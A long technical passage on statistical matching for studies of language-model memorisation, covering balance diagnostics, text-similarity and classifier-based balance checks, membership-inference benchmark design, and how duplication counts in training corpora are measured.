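
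All these checks examine one or two covariates at a time. Rubin (2001), in *Using Propensity Scores to Help Design Observational Studies*, checks many covariates together by fitting the propensity score again on the matched data. He matched 3,510 male smokers with men who had never smoked. Matching reduced the gap between the groups on the original score from 1.09 standard deviations to 0.08, but on a new score fitted to the matched men, the groups still differed by 0.39. The matching had removed differences along one combination of covariates and left smaller ones along others. Rubin then divided the men into ten classes by the new score and reweighted them, which reduced the gap to 0.07. Text-only classifiers apply a similar idea to the words themselves.

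### Rare tokens behind an equal mean

Text makes these problems harder because every covariate is only a summary of the text. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) reviews studies that adjust for differences in text. Researchers must first reduce the text to something simpler, such as word counts or topics, and some then assume that the summary captures everything relevant.

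Two sequences can have the same mean token frequency but differ greatly in their rarest tokens. Suppose every token in one 64-token sequence has a log10 frequency of 5.0, while in another, 60 tokens have 5.2 and four have 2.0. Both means are exactly 5.0, but the four rare tokens are a thousand times rarer than any token in the first sequence. The median is misleading here because it is higher in the second sequence (5.2 against 5.0), which suggests a more common vocabulary.

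If the memorised group consists of sequences like the first and the controls of sequences like the second, the groups will appear perfectly matched on the mean. The rare tokens could then cause a difference in a layer close to the input. Comparing the minimum frequency, or the share of tokens below some frequency cut-off, would reveal the imbalance. So would a yes/no covariate for whether a sequence contains any rare token. If 10% of the memorised sequences and 30% of the controls contain one, the standardised difference is −0.52.

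Stuart recommends checking balance on all available covariates, including those left out of the match. A researcher who matched on the mean can therefore check balance on the minimum without losing any matches, and add it to the match only if it is badly unbalanced.

### Where 0.1 and 0.25 come from

The two common thresholds have less evidence behind them than their popularity suggests. Austin attributes the 0.1 threshold to other researchers and says that there is no clear consensus. If a covariate is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, a standardised difference of 0.1 means that 54% of one group lies above the median of the other, and that group membership explains 0.25% of the covariate's variance. These figures show that the imbalance in the covariate is small, but they don't measure the error in the result.

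Austin reports a proposal that a difference of 0.1 indicates meaningful imbalance. *Optimal Caliper Width for Propensity Score Matching of Three Treatment Groups* cites the converse, that any difference below 0.1 indicates negligible imbalance, but this does not follow from the proposal.

The threshold of 0.25 is also still in use, for example in *Multisystemic Therapy and Functional Family Therapy Compared on their Effectiveness*, a comparison of two treatments for young people. Stuart credits it to Rubin's paper, together with an acceptable range of 0.5 to 2 for variance ratios. But Rubin says that the mean propensity scores of the two groups should be less than half a standard deviation apart, unless the covariates are nearly symmetric with nearly equal variances and the groups are about equal in size. He calls variance ratios of 1/2 or 2 "far too extreme". His guidelines state when a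 researcher can trust a regression to correct the remaining differences, and they do not justify skipping the regression.

A difference of a quarter of a standard deviation does appear in Rubin's paper, as the smallest one in a table of how well regression removes bias. The table takes its figures from simulations by Cochran and Rubin in 1973, in which the outcome followed a curve but the regression fitted a straight line. At that difference, the regression removed these percentages of the original bias:

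| Variance ratio | Mild curve, rising | Mild curve, falling | Strong curve, rising | Strong curve, falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62 | 298 | 48 | −304 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| 1/2 | 298 | 62 | −304 | 48 |

A figure of 100 means that no bias remained, 298 means that regression overshot and left about twice the original bias in the opposite direction, and −304 means that it multiplied the original bias by four. With equal variances, regression removed almost all of the bias. With a variance ratio of 2 or 1/2, it left between a third and a half of the bias in the better cases. A difference below 0.25 therefore does not protect against bias if the variances differ twofold. In the worked example, the variance ratio for log count is 3.7 before matching and 1.0 for the three matched pairs, but 2.3 if M4 is forced into a pair with C7.

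### From a remaining difference to a possible error

No single threshold can suit every covariate, because the harm depends on how strongly the covariate affects the measurement. Austin makes this point about patients' prognosis: a close match matters more on a strong predictor of the outcome than on a weak one. For a roughly straight-line relationship, the calculation takes one line:

$$\text{possible error}=\text{remaining difference}\times\text{slope}$$

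The difference must be in the covariate's own units, and the slope is the change in the measurement per unit of that covariate, with the others held constant. For the three accepted pairs, with the slopes assumed earlier:

| Covariate | Standardised difference | Remaining difference | Slope | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log10 count | 0.099 | 0.144 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Mean log10 token frequency | −0.11 | −0.033 | 1 | −0.03 |

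Log count causes twice as much error as token frequency, even though log count passes the 0.1 threshold and token frequency fails it. The two errors partly cancel, which gives the error of 0.04 calculated earlier. This cancellation is luck, so a cautious researcher would add the sizes of the errors and allow for a total error of 0.1. An error that large would hardly matter if memorised sequences were more active by 2, but it could account for all of a difference of 0.08.

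The same calculation can convert an acceptable error into a limit on the difference between groups. If a researcher will accept an error of 0.02 from each covariate, the mean log counts may differ by 0.04, or about 10% in copies, and the mean log token frequencies by 0.02. As standardised differences, these limits are 0.03 and 0.07, both stricter than 0.1. A covariate with no effect on the measurement could differ by any amount.

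The researcher can estimate the slopes from the non-memorised sequences set aside for choosing bin widths. An estimate from a few hundred sequences will be rough, so it is safer to use the upper end of its confidence interval. If activity rises steeply between one and ten copies and then levels off, a single slope will be wrong for both ranges, so the researcher should do the calculation separately for each band of counts.

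### Balanced data and unreliable intervals

A fixed threshold also ignores the size of the study. As a sample grows, its confidence intervals narrow, but a systematic difference of 0.1 remains 0.1. Suppose activity rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of a covariate. A standardised difference of 0.1 then causes an error of 0.03 standard deviations of activity. For a plain difference in means between two groups of equal size, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value this often:

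| Sequences per group | Standard error, in standard deviations | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 68% |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 15% |

Medical researchers apply the same 0.1 threshold to much larger samples than these. *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates*, a comparison of three ways to identify breast cancer patients, set the threshold in advance and met it on all 13 covariates. Its smallest comparison had 555,617 pairs, and with that many, chance alone would produce standardised differences of about 0.002. Memorisation researchers can also collect very large samples of lightly repeated text, and for those 0.1 is probably much too lenient.

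Heng, Shen and Guo (2026), in *Propensity Score Propagation*, simulated a fixed population of 1,000 units with five covariates and assigned treatment 1,000 times under each of two mechanisms. They also varied how the treatment effect differed between units. They used full matching, which sorts every unit into a set with at least one treated unit and one control. After matching, the average absolute standardised difference was below 0.035 for each covariate.

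| Treatment mechanism | Effect pattern | Average error | Half-width of interval | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 30% |

The true effects were about 1.0 and 1.2, so the errors were moderate, but in every setting the average error exceeded the half-width of the interval. Intervals calculated from the true treatment probabilities had 94% to 96% coverage.

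Heng and colleagues attribute the low coverage to inexact matching, and their formulas suggest a more specific cause. The outcome depended on the absolute values of two covariates and the cubes of two others, while the chance of treatment rose with squared products of covariates. Treated units would therefore tend to have extreme values in both directions, which hardly move the mean. Variance ratios, or standardised differences of the absolute values, would probably have shown the problem. Full matching may have made it worse by keeping treated units that had few comparable controls, much like forcing M4 onto C7. Coverage need not be as low as 2% in a study that drops such units, but standardised differences of 0.03 don't prove that its intervals are sound.

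Their own remedy estimates the treatment probabilities 100 times from random subsamples, calculates an interval each time, and reports the range that covers all of them. Coverage rose to almost 100%, with intervals 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as those based on the true probabilities. When they reanalysed data on 1,819 college students, they also analysed each covariate as if it were the outcome. Since treatment cannot affect a covariate measured beforehand, the interval should include zero. All 20 intervals from the new method included zero, whereas ordinary matching left noticeable imbalance. This check is useful but shares a weakness with significance tests, because a wide interval includes zero more easily.

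Jin's simulations suggest that comparing whole distributions of activity requires more caution than comparing averages. With six covariates and 5,000 units, intervals for the average effect contained the true value 72% of the time, but 95% bands for the two groups' distributions contained both true curves only 57% of the time. With three covariates, the bands contained both curves 94% of the time.

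### The table to publish

A balance table lets readers judge the match for themselves. *Measuring the burden of nosocomial infection in cancer patients* gives a good example from medicine. For each covariate, before and after matching, it reports both groups' means, the standardised difference, the variance ratio, and the average and largest gaps between the cumulative distributions (the largest is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). After matching, the difference in age fell from 0.41 to −0.07, but the size of the difference in marital status rose slightly, from −0.05 to 0.07. Stuart notes that such increases are common for covariates that were nearly balanced at the start, and that they matter only if the covariate strongly affects the outcome.

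For the worked example, the core of the table would be:

| Measure | All memorised | All candidates | Matched memorised | Matched controls | Standardised difference before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Mean log10 count | 2.03 | 1.43 | 1.17 | 1.03 | 0.42 | 0.099 |
| Median copies | 51 | 15 | 12 | 10 | – | – |
| Range of copies | 3–40,000 | 2–1,200 | 3–90 | 2–60 | – | – |
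| Mean log10 token frequency | 4.73 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.70 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Share of code | 25% | 29% | 33% | 33% | −0.08 | 0 |
| Length in tokens | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

A full study should add the minimum token frequency, the quartiles of the count, and the product of log count and token frequency. It should also give the possible error from each covariate, and the variance ratio and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for each continuous one. A note under the table should give the standard deviation used, the caliper or bin edges, and the most times any control appears.

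The table should also show how many memorised sequences the study dropped at each duplication count, because a small overall loss can include most of the heavily repeated text. In the earlier example of a shortage, suppose the study finds no control for 440 of its 10,000 memorised sequences, a loss of 4.4%. If 400 of those 440 are among the 600 sequences with more than 1,000 copies, the study has lost two thirds of its heavily repeated text.

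## Tests on the text alone: human ratings and classifiers

A balance table covers only the properties a researcher has thought to measure. Memorised sequences and controls can match on duplication count, length, domain and token frequency even if one group is mostly cookie notices and the other mostly recipes. Both are web text made of common words, but a layer that responds to legal phrasing would separate them even if it had nothing to do with memorisation. A researcher can look for such differences by asking people to compare the matched texts or by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

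### Turning documents into distances

Matching on wording requires a representation, which is a list of numbers that stands for each text, and a distance between two such lists. Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2019), in *Matching with Text Data*, crossed 26 representations with five distances to get 130 methods. The representations were of these kinds:

- **Word counts** (nine versions). Each number is how often a word or phrase occurs in the document. Some versions give less weight to words found in many documents, or leave out very common and very rare words.
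- **Topic proportions** (12 versions). A topic model groups words that tend to occur together, and describes each document by its share of each topic.
- **Word embeddings** (five versions). A neural network gives words with similar uses similar lists of numbers, and a document gets the weighted average of its words.

Four of the distances are familiar from earlier sections: Euclidean, Mahalanobis, propensity-score and coarsened exact. The fifth is the cosine distance,

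$$d_{\cos}(a,b)=1-\frac{\sum_w a_w b_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w a_w^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w b_w^2}}$$

where $a_w$ and $b_w$ are the counts of word $w$ in the two documents. It is 0 if both use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common. Length drops out, so a document and two copies of it pasted together are at distance 0, whereas the Euclidean distance would treat them as different.

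Mozer and colleagues took 3,361 articles published in 2014 and 2015 and used the methods to pair those from Fox News with those from CNN. The methods disagreed widely. Together they found 30,647 different pairs, and 77% of these were each found by only one method.

### How people rated the pairs

The researchers then asked 505 people online to rate pairs from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (the same event), after some training with a scoring guide. They discarded the answers of 52 people who failed an attention check. Each of 505 sampled pairs received between six and eleven ratings. The results for some of the methods were:

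| Representation | Distance | Pairs found | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | cosine | 582 | 7.06 |
| 30 topics | coarsened exact, three bins | 50 | 5.69 |
| 10 topics | coarsened exact, two bins | 1,605 | 1.41 |

Cosine distance on word counts did best overall, and details such as the weighting made little difference. Coarsened exact matching accepted almost any pair with two bins per covariate and almost none with three, a common problem with binning.

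Mozer and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts a pair's rating from 104 of the distances, and its predictions correlated at 0.94 with people's ratings of 472 other pairs. A researcher could therefore have people rate a few hundred pairs, several times each, and then use a regression to screen many more matches between documents of the same kind.

These results don't transfer directly to memorised text. The readers judged whether two articles covered the same story, but a memorisation study would have to ask a different question, such as whether two passages are the same kind of text. Few readers would notice if one passage contained a token a thousand times rarer than any in the other. The cosine distance between sequences of 64 tokens may also mostly reflect words like "the" and "of", because the sequences contain so few words.

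A very small distance can also be a bad sign. The control closest to a memorised licence passage, for example, is likely to be a near-duplicate or another passage of the same licence, which is the overmatching described in the first section. Excluding candidates that come from the same document as the memorised sequence, or share a long run of tokens with it, would prevent most of this overmatching.

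### Medical notes that the numbers missed

Mozer, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging text data for causal inference using electronic health records*, tested whether balancing groups on numerical data also balances them on text. They studied 2,625 intensive-care patients with sepsis, about half of whom had an ultrasound scan of the heart. Each patient's record included 45 numerical and demographic covariates and notes by doctors and nurses. Clinicians chose 30 more covariates that could be read from the notes, such as mentions of particular drugs.

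Before matching, 16 of the 30 text covariates had standardised differences above 0.1. Propensity-score matching on the structured data balanced those data but left several text covariates clearly unequal. The researchers then kept the same caliper on the score and chose among the patients within it by the cosine distance between their notes. This made the text covariates much more similar between the groups and kept the other covariates balanced.

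An earlier analysis of 2,401 patients, in *Matching with Text Data*, illustrates the size of the problem. The notes mentioned Lasix, a heart failure drug, for 28% of patients without a scan and 10% of those with one, a standardised difference of about 0.47. Matching on the propensity score reduced this gap only slightly.

The imbalance in the notes may not have affected the result much. In the larger study, after matching on the score alone, the survival rate was 9.2 percentage points higher for patients who had the scan than for those who didn't. After matching on the notes as well, the difference was 7.5 points. Each estimate has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

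A memorisation researcher could do the same by requiring the same domain and a duplication count within a caliper, then choosing the candidate with the most similar words. The best word-count version in the earlier analysis left out terms that occurred in fewer than four notes. Because rare tokens are related to memorisation, a memorisation study should instead keep them or match on them separately.

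### A classifier as a balance check

People can't read 5,000 pairs, and a list of text covariates contains only what its compilers thought of. A text-only classifier searches all the words at once. The check works as follows:

1. Label every matched sequence as memorised or control.
2. Put 80% of the pairs in a training set and the rest in a test set, keeping partners together.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the text. A common choice is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses word counts and ignores word order.
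4. Let the classifier score every sequence in the test set.
5. Repeat with other splits until each pair has been in the test set once.

The usual summary is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen memorised sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen control:

$$\text{AUC}=P(s_1>s_0)+\tfrac12P(s_1=s_0)$$

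where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the two scores. An AUC of 1 means that the classifier separates the groups perfectly, and 0.5 means that it has found no difference. The test set is essential, because a classifier can always learn the exact texts it trained on.

The classifier test is a version of Rubin's check, which fits a new propensity score to the matched data. Here the covariates are words. The AUC can also be converted to a standardised difference, the scale used in the balance table. If the scores are normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, a standardised difference of $d$ in the score gives an AUC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.53, 0.25 to 0.57, and 1 to 0.76. An AUC of 0.57 would fail most balance thresholds, even though it may look close to chance.

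If the AUC is too high, the researcher can look at which words the classifier relies on, add them to the covariates, and match again.

### When 0.5 means little

The AUC in a small study can be near 0.5 by chance. If the groups are the same, the standard error with $n$ sequences in each is about $\sqrt{1/(6n)}$, so the AUC can easily fall between 0.4 and 0.6 with 64 pairs, and between 0.49 and 0.51 with 5,000. With few pairs the classifier has little to learn from, so it may miss a difference that a larger sample would reveal. The AUC can be compared with the range obtained by randomly swapping the labels within pairs and repeating the whole procedure many times.

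The classifier may also be too weak to detect a difference. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021), in *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, generated two groups of texts with known differences in word preference. With a vocabulary of 16 words, a bag-of-words classifier labelled 54% of texts correctly when the differences were small and essentially all of them when the differences were large. With full sentences from the language model GPT-2, accuracy ranged from 54% to 85%, and larger differences in preference didn't always raise it, because the model's grammar conflicted with some of the preferred words. In real text, a bag-of-words classifier could perform at chance if the groups differ only in word order. A stronger classifier is worth trying before accepting a match.

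Splitting partners between the training and test sets causes a less obvious error. Suppose the memorised sequence M1 is in the training set and its control C1 is in the test set. The classifier learns M1's words as signs of memorised text, then gives C1 a high score because the pair was matched for similar wording. Over many pairs, such mistakes push the AUC below 0.5 and can cancel out a real difference. If several memorised sequences share a control, they and the control all belong in the same part of the split.

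Passages from one document can have the opposite effect and inflate the classifier's score. If 50 memorised sequences come from one licence, a classifier can learn to recognise that licence in training and find it again in the test set. The imbalance is real, but it concerns one document rather than memorised text in general. The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from books. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.91, which fell to 0.80 when no author appeared in both the training and test sets.

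Pairing also makes it possible to measure the share of test pairs in which the memorised sequence scores higher than its own control. This measure is more sensitive than the AUC because differences in subject between pairs, which can mask a small difference in wording in the AUC, cancel out within each pair.

### How blind classifiers beat membership tests

Das and colleagues developed their classifiers for a different purpose, to check how membership inference attacks were being evaluated. These attacks try to determine from a model's output whether a text was in its training data. Researchers usually test them on known members and presumed non-members, and many had collected the non-members afterwards from newer texts. An attack could then succeed just by recognising newer text.

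To test for this, Das and colleagues tried to separate members from non-members without using any model. They beat the best published attack on all eight collections they examined:

| Collection | Measure | Best attack | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
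| arXiv, all months against one | members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the margins are tiny, but a text-only method should do no better than chance on a valid collection. On WikiMIA, checking whether a passage mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of members, more than the best attack did. Even scientific papers one month apart differed in vocabulary. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term connected with a conference whose deadline was that month.

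LAION-MI, a set of image captions, is the closest parallel to a matched study. Its creators trained a classifier on the captions and kept a subset in which members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. Das and colleagues could still pick out unusual members by single characters, including Cyrillic letters. AUC can therefore be near 0.5 even when a minority of sequences are easy to recognise. As well as AUC, a memorisation study should report the share of memorised sequences that the classifier finds at a 1% false-alarm rate. That share should be about 1%.

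These problems persist in membership research. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, found that most of the studies they compared used collections assembled after the fact.

### Choosing texts that the classifier cannot place

A researcher who finds a difference can also use the classifier to remove it. Eichler, Champeil and colleagues (2024), in *Nob-MIAs*, tried this on books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The members came from a 2019 collection that many models trained on, and the non-members were books that the library added later. They used only books first published between 1850 and 1910, to avoid differences in period, and removed the library's own prefaces.

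They compared a random selection with two ways of choosing books. One way was to match a single number, the share of a book's seven-character strings that also occur in the other member books. The algorithm added non-members one at a time, always taking the book that brought the distribution of this share closest to that of the members. The other way was to train a classifier on a random sample, let it score the remaining books, and keep those with scores nearest 0.5. A new classifier then tested each selection:

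| Selection | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance in overlap | AUC | Members found at 1% false alarms | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.222 | 0.84 | 3% | 63% |
| Matched on overlap | 0.034 | 0.82 | 5% | 49% |
| Scores near 0.5 | – | 0.58 | 6% | 20% |

Matching on overlap made the groups almost identical in overlap but hardly changed how well the classifier could separate them. A balance table with overlap as its only text covariate would have made the groups look very well matched.

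Keeping books with scores near 0.5 worked much better, because the classifier's score is an estimated propensity score with words as covariates. A score estimated from a limited sample balances the words less exactly than the true score would. This probably explains why the AUC stayed at 0.58, equivalent to a standardised difference of about 0.29. The share of members found at a 1% false-alarm rate did not fall, so this selection may also have left recognisable outliers.

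The selection affected the attacks unevenly. The AUC of the strongest attack, which combines 52 others, fell from 0.74 to 0.63 on OpenLLaMA-3B, but only from 0.69 to 0.67 on Pythia-2.8B.

This method discards every text whose group is easy to guess, so the remaining texts may be unusual. Matching memorised sequences and controls on the classifier's score over its whole range would keep more texts.

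A memorisation study should aim for a score close to 0.5 if it compares a model's activity on recited and unrecited text, but not if its purpose is to find which wording leads to memorisation. If chance alone had decided which texts entered the training data, no property of the text could predict membership, but wording can still influence which texts the model memorises.

### Matching whole distributions

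In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a collection that passes the classifier test from the start. They used OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and covered nine domains, including web pages, code, scientific papers and mathematics problems. Each domain has about 217,000 tokens of members and as many of non-members.

**Filtering the non-members.** The researchers took candidates from the same sources as the training data. For each one they looked up every run of 13 tokens in the training corpus and calculated

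$$\eta=\frac{\text{number of its 13-token runs found in the corpus}}{\text{number of its 13-token runs}}$$

Shi and colleagues kept a candidate only if its overlap with the training text, $\eta$, was below 20%. An earlier collection had allowed 80%, so its "non-members" could consist largely of training text. The texts that Shi and colleagues kept had an average overlap of 5.3%.

**Sampling on either side of a quality threshold.** OLMo 2's developers selected some of the training data by quality, for example by keeping only web pages above a certain classifier score and code from GitHub projects with at least two stars. The rejected texts are non-members, but their average quality is lower than that of the members. Shi and colleagues therefore took non-members from just below the threshold and members from just above it. In the web domain, the two groups' average quality scores were 0.01809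 and 0.01811.

**Choosing members to fit.** With the non-members fixed, the researchers searched for the set of members whose words were most similar overall. They measured this by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the token distributions $p$ and $q$ of the two groups:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_w p_w\log_2\frac{p_w}{m_w}+\frac12\sum_w q_w\log_2\frac{q_w}{m_w},\qquad m_w=\frac{p_w+q_w}{2}$$

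The measure of token difference between the groups is 0 if every token has the same share in both and 1 if they have no tokens in common. Where texts had dates, the search also penalised differences between the groups in the mean and spread of those dates. Both groups had to contain the same number of texts, and their total lengths could differ by at most 250 tokens.

Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the researchers used simulated annealing, which changes the current set step by step and usually keeps a change only if it improves the fit. It occasionally accepts a change that worsens the fit, which stops it from settling too early on a mediocre set. The final divergences ranged from 0.01 to 0.15.

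A bag-of-words classifier then reached an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 in every domain, with a mean of 0.50. This is much better than the 0.58 for the Gutenberg books. However, the web domain has only 150 texts per group, so its AUC can be off by about 0.07. The classifier also relies on differences in word frequency, which the search had just minimised. Because the word totals match over the whole collection, a word that is too common among the members in the training set must be too rare among those in the test set, which may lower the AUC slightly. A classifier that uses word order would be a more independent test.

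To find out how much the alignment mattered, Shi and colleagues replaced the chosen members with random ones in seven domains, keeping only the number of texts and tokens equal, and compared the results of 14 attacks. Each attack's AUC changed significantly in three to six of the seven domains, and the largest change was 0.42. For comparison, the best attack averaged only 0.68 on the aligned texts.

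The changes had no consistent direction. On mathematical web pages, misalignment raised one attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31. The first attack was based on perplexity, and the second also accounted for how compressible the text is. Unequal wording can therefore hide a real difference or create a false one, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

The collection matches groups rather than pairs, so any given member and non-member may not resemble each other. This is fine for comparing group averages, but a study of individual pairs would need a different design.

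The collection also matches members with non-members rather than memorised text with non-memorised text. Its web-domain members each occurred nine times in the training data, while the non-members are by definition absent. For a memorisation study, the researcher would have to choose controls from the members that fail the prefix test, and make the search match the distribution of duplication counts as well.

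Sampling on either side of a threshold is harder to apply here. Comparing sequences that barely pass the prefix test with sequences that fail it by one token would remove much of the contrast under study, as matching on loss does.

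## Corpus counts: heavily repeated sequences without an equal control

In the worked example, the memorised sequence M4 has 40,000 copies and no control within its caliper. The nearest candidate, C7, has 1,200. A better distance measure can't help if suitable controls are missing, so matching a sequence like M4 depends on whether a real corpus contains non-memorised text with tens of thousands of copies. Matching also relies on recorded counts, which are often a poor measure of how much the model was trained on a text.

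### How quickly repeated text runs out

The number of sequences falls very quickly as duplication rises. Carlini and colleagues expected a uniform sample of 50,000 sequences from the Pile to contain almost no highly duplicated ones, so they sampled by bands of copy count. Each band was only 19% wide, for example 724 to 861 copies, and they stopped at the first band that held too few sequences. They report results up to about 900 copies, so the Pile has enough sequences up to at least that count for a much tighter match than the factor of 1.6 in the worked example.

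The best figure for higher counts comes from *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), which examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. More than 700,000 distinct sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times each. Together they occupy at least 700 million starting positions, or about 0.1% of the corpus.

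These sequences overlap, however, so controls from the same notice are not independent evidence. A 600-token notice contains 501 different sequences of 100 tokens, so 700,000 sequences could come from as few as 1,400 such notices.

The number of sequences with close to 40,000 copies depends on how steeply sequence counts fall as copy counts rise. If the number of sequences with at least $c$ copies is proportional to $1/c$, SlimPajama would have about 17,000 sequences within M4's caliper of 25,000 to 63,000 copies. If it is proportional to $1/c^2$, there would be about 900. If the model has memorised 95% of them, about 800 or 50 possible controls would remain, respectively, before allowing for overlap.

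### What share is memorised at each count

The share that Carlini and colleagues found to be memorised at a given count varies greatly between models and tests:

| Model | Copies | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, with 150 tokens of context | 100 | 53.6% |
| T5-XL (3B), filling in deleted tokens | 100 | 3.5% |
| 1.5B model trained on C4, a web corpus | under 35 | 3.6% |
| The same, trained on C4 without exact repeats | under 35 in the original C4 | 1.2% |

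In the first row, controls are already a minority at 100 copies. Sävje's result implies that matching without replacement would have problems at that count, which is far below M4's.

Memorisation was less common in a random sample. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Kiyomaru, Sugiura and colleagues, 2024) sampled about 30,000 continuations of 50 tokens from each of two training corpora. Among text with up to 100 copies, the memorised share peaked at about 40%, even with long prompts.

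Most sequences in the memorised group have high copy counts, at which controls are scarce. Prashanth and colleagues list roughly 1.9 million sequences as memorised by the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, and about 84% of these have six or more copies.

### Token frequency and templates

Prashanth and colleagues compared memorised text with the rest of the Pile and found visibly different medians for duplication count and perplexity. Some other properties differed in spread instead, with memorised values more tightly concentrated, which a check on means alone would miss.

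Token frequency also affects how much of a control the model reproduces. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) scored Pythia outputs by the share of two-token runs that matched the true continuation, and called a sequence memorised if the share exceeded a half. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the score of non-memorised sequences rose from 0.05 to 0.4 as average token frequency rose from 2.5 to 8 on their scale. The score of memorised sequences fell only from 0.80 to 0.71 over the scale's whole range. Part of this contrast arises because the groups were split on the score itself, which limits how far each group's score can move. Still, the model is likely to reproduce parts of controls that have common tokens.

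Memorised and control sequences also differ in their share of templates. Prashanth and colleagues flag a sequence as a template if it repeats a short pattern or counts upwards, like a list of consecutive section numbers. The 12-billion-parameter model reproduced about 55,000 of these and the 70-million-parameter model about 30,000. Over the same range of sizes, the number of memorised sequences that were neither templates nor heavily repeated grew more than thirteenfold. Small models evidently continue simple patterns almost as well as large ones, so reproducing a template is weak evidence that a model has stored it. The simplest remedy is to exclude templates from both groups.

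### Repeated thousands of times, yet not memorised

Text that a model fails to recite after thousands of exposures is unlikely to be typical. Carlini and colleagues print several examples that their 6-billion-parameter model failed:

| Copies | Text | Where the model's output differed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,652 | Advertisement for hiring dumpsters | Questions reworded |
| 5,526 | Software licence in a code comment | One extra comment mark |
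| 4,323 | The same licence, in another comment style | Comment mark in a different place |
| 3,556 | Warning about a time-zone setting | Different file path |
| 3,030 | Catalogue record for the painter Turner | Different ID number |

The licences nearly passed the test. For several of the other sequences, the prompt probably occurs in the corpus with more than one continuation, and the model produced a different one from the one being tested. In some failures, the model corrected an error in the corpus. One conference announcement in the Pile truncates "Kingdom" to "Kingdo". The smallest model reproduced the error, while the two largest completed the word and therefore failed the test.

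At 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs matched the true continuation, but 32.6% appeared, together with their prompt, somewhere in the training data. So the model was reciting another training text for about a fifth of the sequences that failed the test at that count. The gap between the two measures reached 28.4 percentage points at 2,200 copies. If half the sequences at that count passed, the model would have been reciting another training text for more than half of the controls.

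Such controls, like those matched on loss, are poorly suited to a study of storage. A researcher can find them by searching the corpus for each control's prompt followed by the model's output. Near misses that occur nowhere in the corpus need a separate check, such as counting the tokens that differ.

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues report that the scores of their non-memorised sequences fell from 0.18 to 0 between 18 and 60 repetitions, which suggests complete misses. Both results suggest that heavily repeated controls differ from lightly repeated ones. Neither shows what a typical heavily repeated control looks like, because Zhang and colleagues do not define repetition clearly and the printed examples from the Pile are only a selection.

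### Which stretch of text the count covers

Studies that report a "duplication count" do not all count the same thing:

| Study | Text counted | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Prompt and continuation together | Occurrences |
| Prashanth and colleagues | 32-token continuation | Occurrences |
| Kiyomaru and colleagues | 50-token continuation | Documents |

The count can differ greatly depending on whether it covers the whole sequence or only the continuation. One memorised sequence in the Pile begins with text specific to a consulting firm's website and continues with a standard equal-opportunity statement. The whole sequence appears three times, but the continuation alone probably appears much more often.

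The prompt's count matters too, because the model must choose among everything that has followed the prompt. If $c(p)$ is the number of times the prompt occurs and $c(ps)$ the number of times it occurs with this continuation, the useful quantity is

$$\pi=\frac{c(ps)}{c(p)}$$

Suppose a prompt occurs 90,000 times, followed 60,000 times by one continuation and 30,000 times by another. A model that has learned these proportions will produce the first continuation under greedy decoding. The sequence with the second continuation therefore fails the test, although its 30,000 copies put it inside M4's caliper. If M4's prompt always leads to the same continuation, the two sequences match on count, but $\pi=1$ for M4 and $\pi=1/3$ for the other. Prashanth and colleagues found that memorised text, apart from templates, tends to have unpredictable prompts. They suggest that such prompts often precede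 only one continuation and so act as an index to it.

Exposure also depends on timing. Kiyomaru and colleagues recorded the last training step at which each continuation appeared, and found that text that did not appear late in training was memorised less often, even if it was frequent. So two sequences with 50 copies each are not equally exposed if one last appeared halfway through training and the other near the end.

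### Near-duplicates

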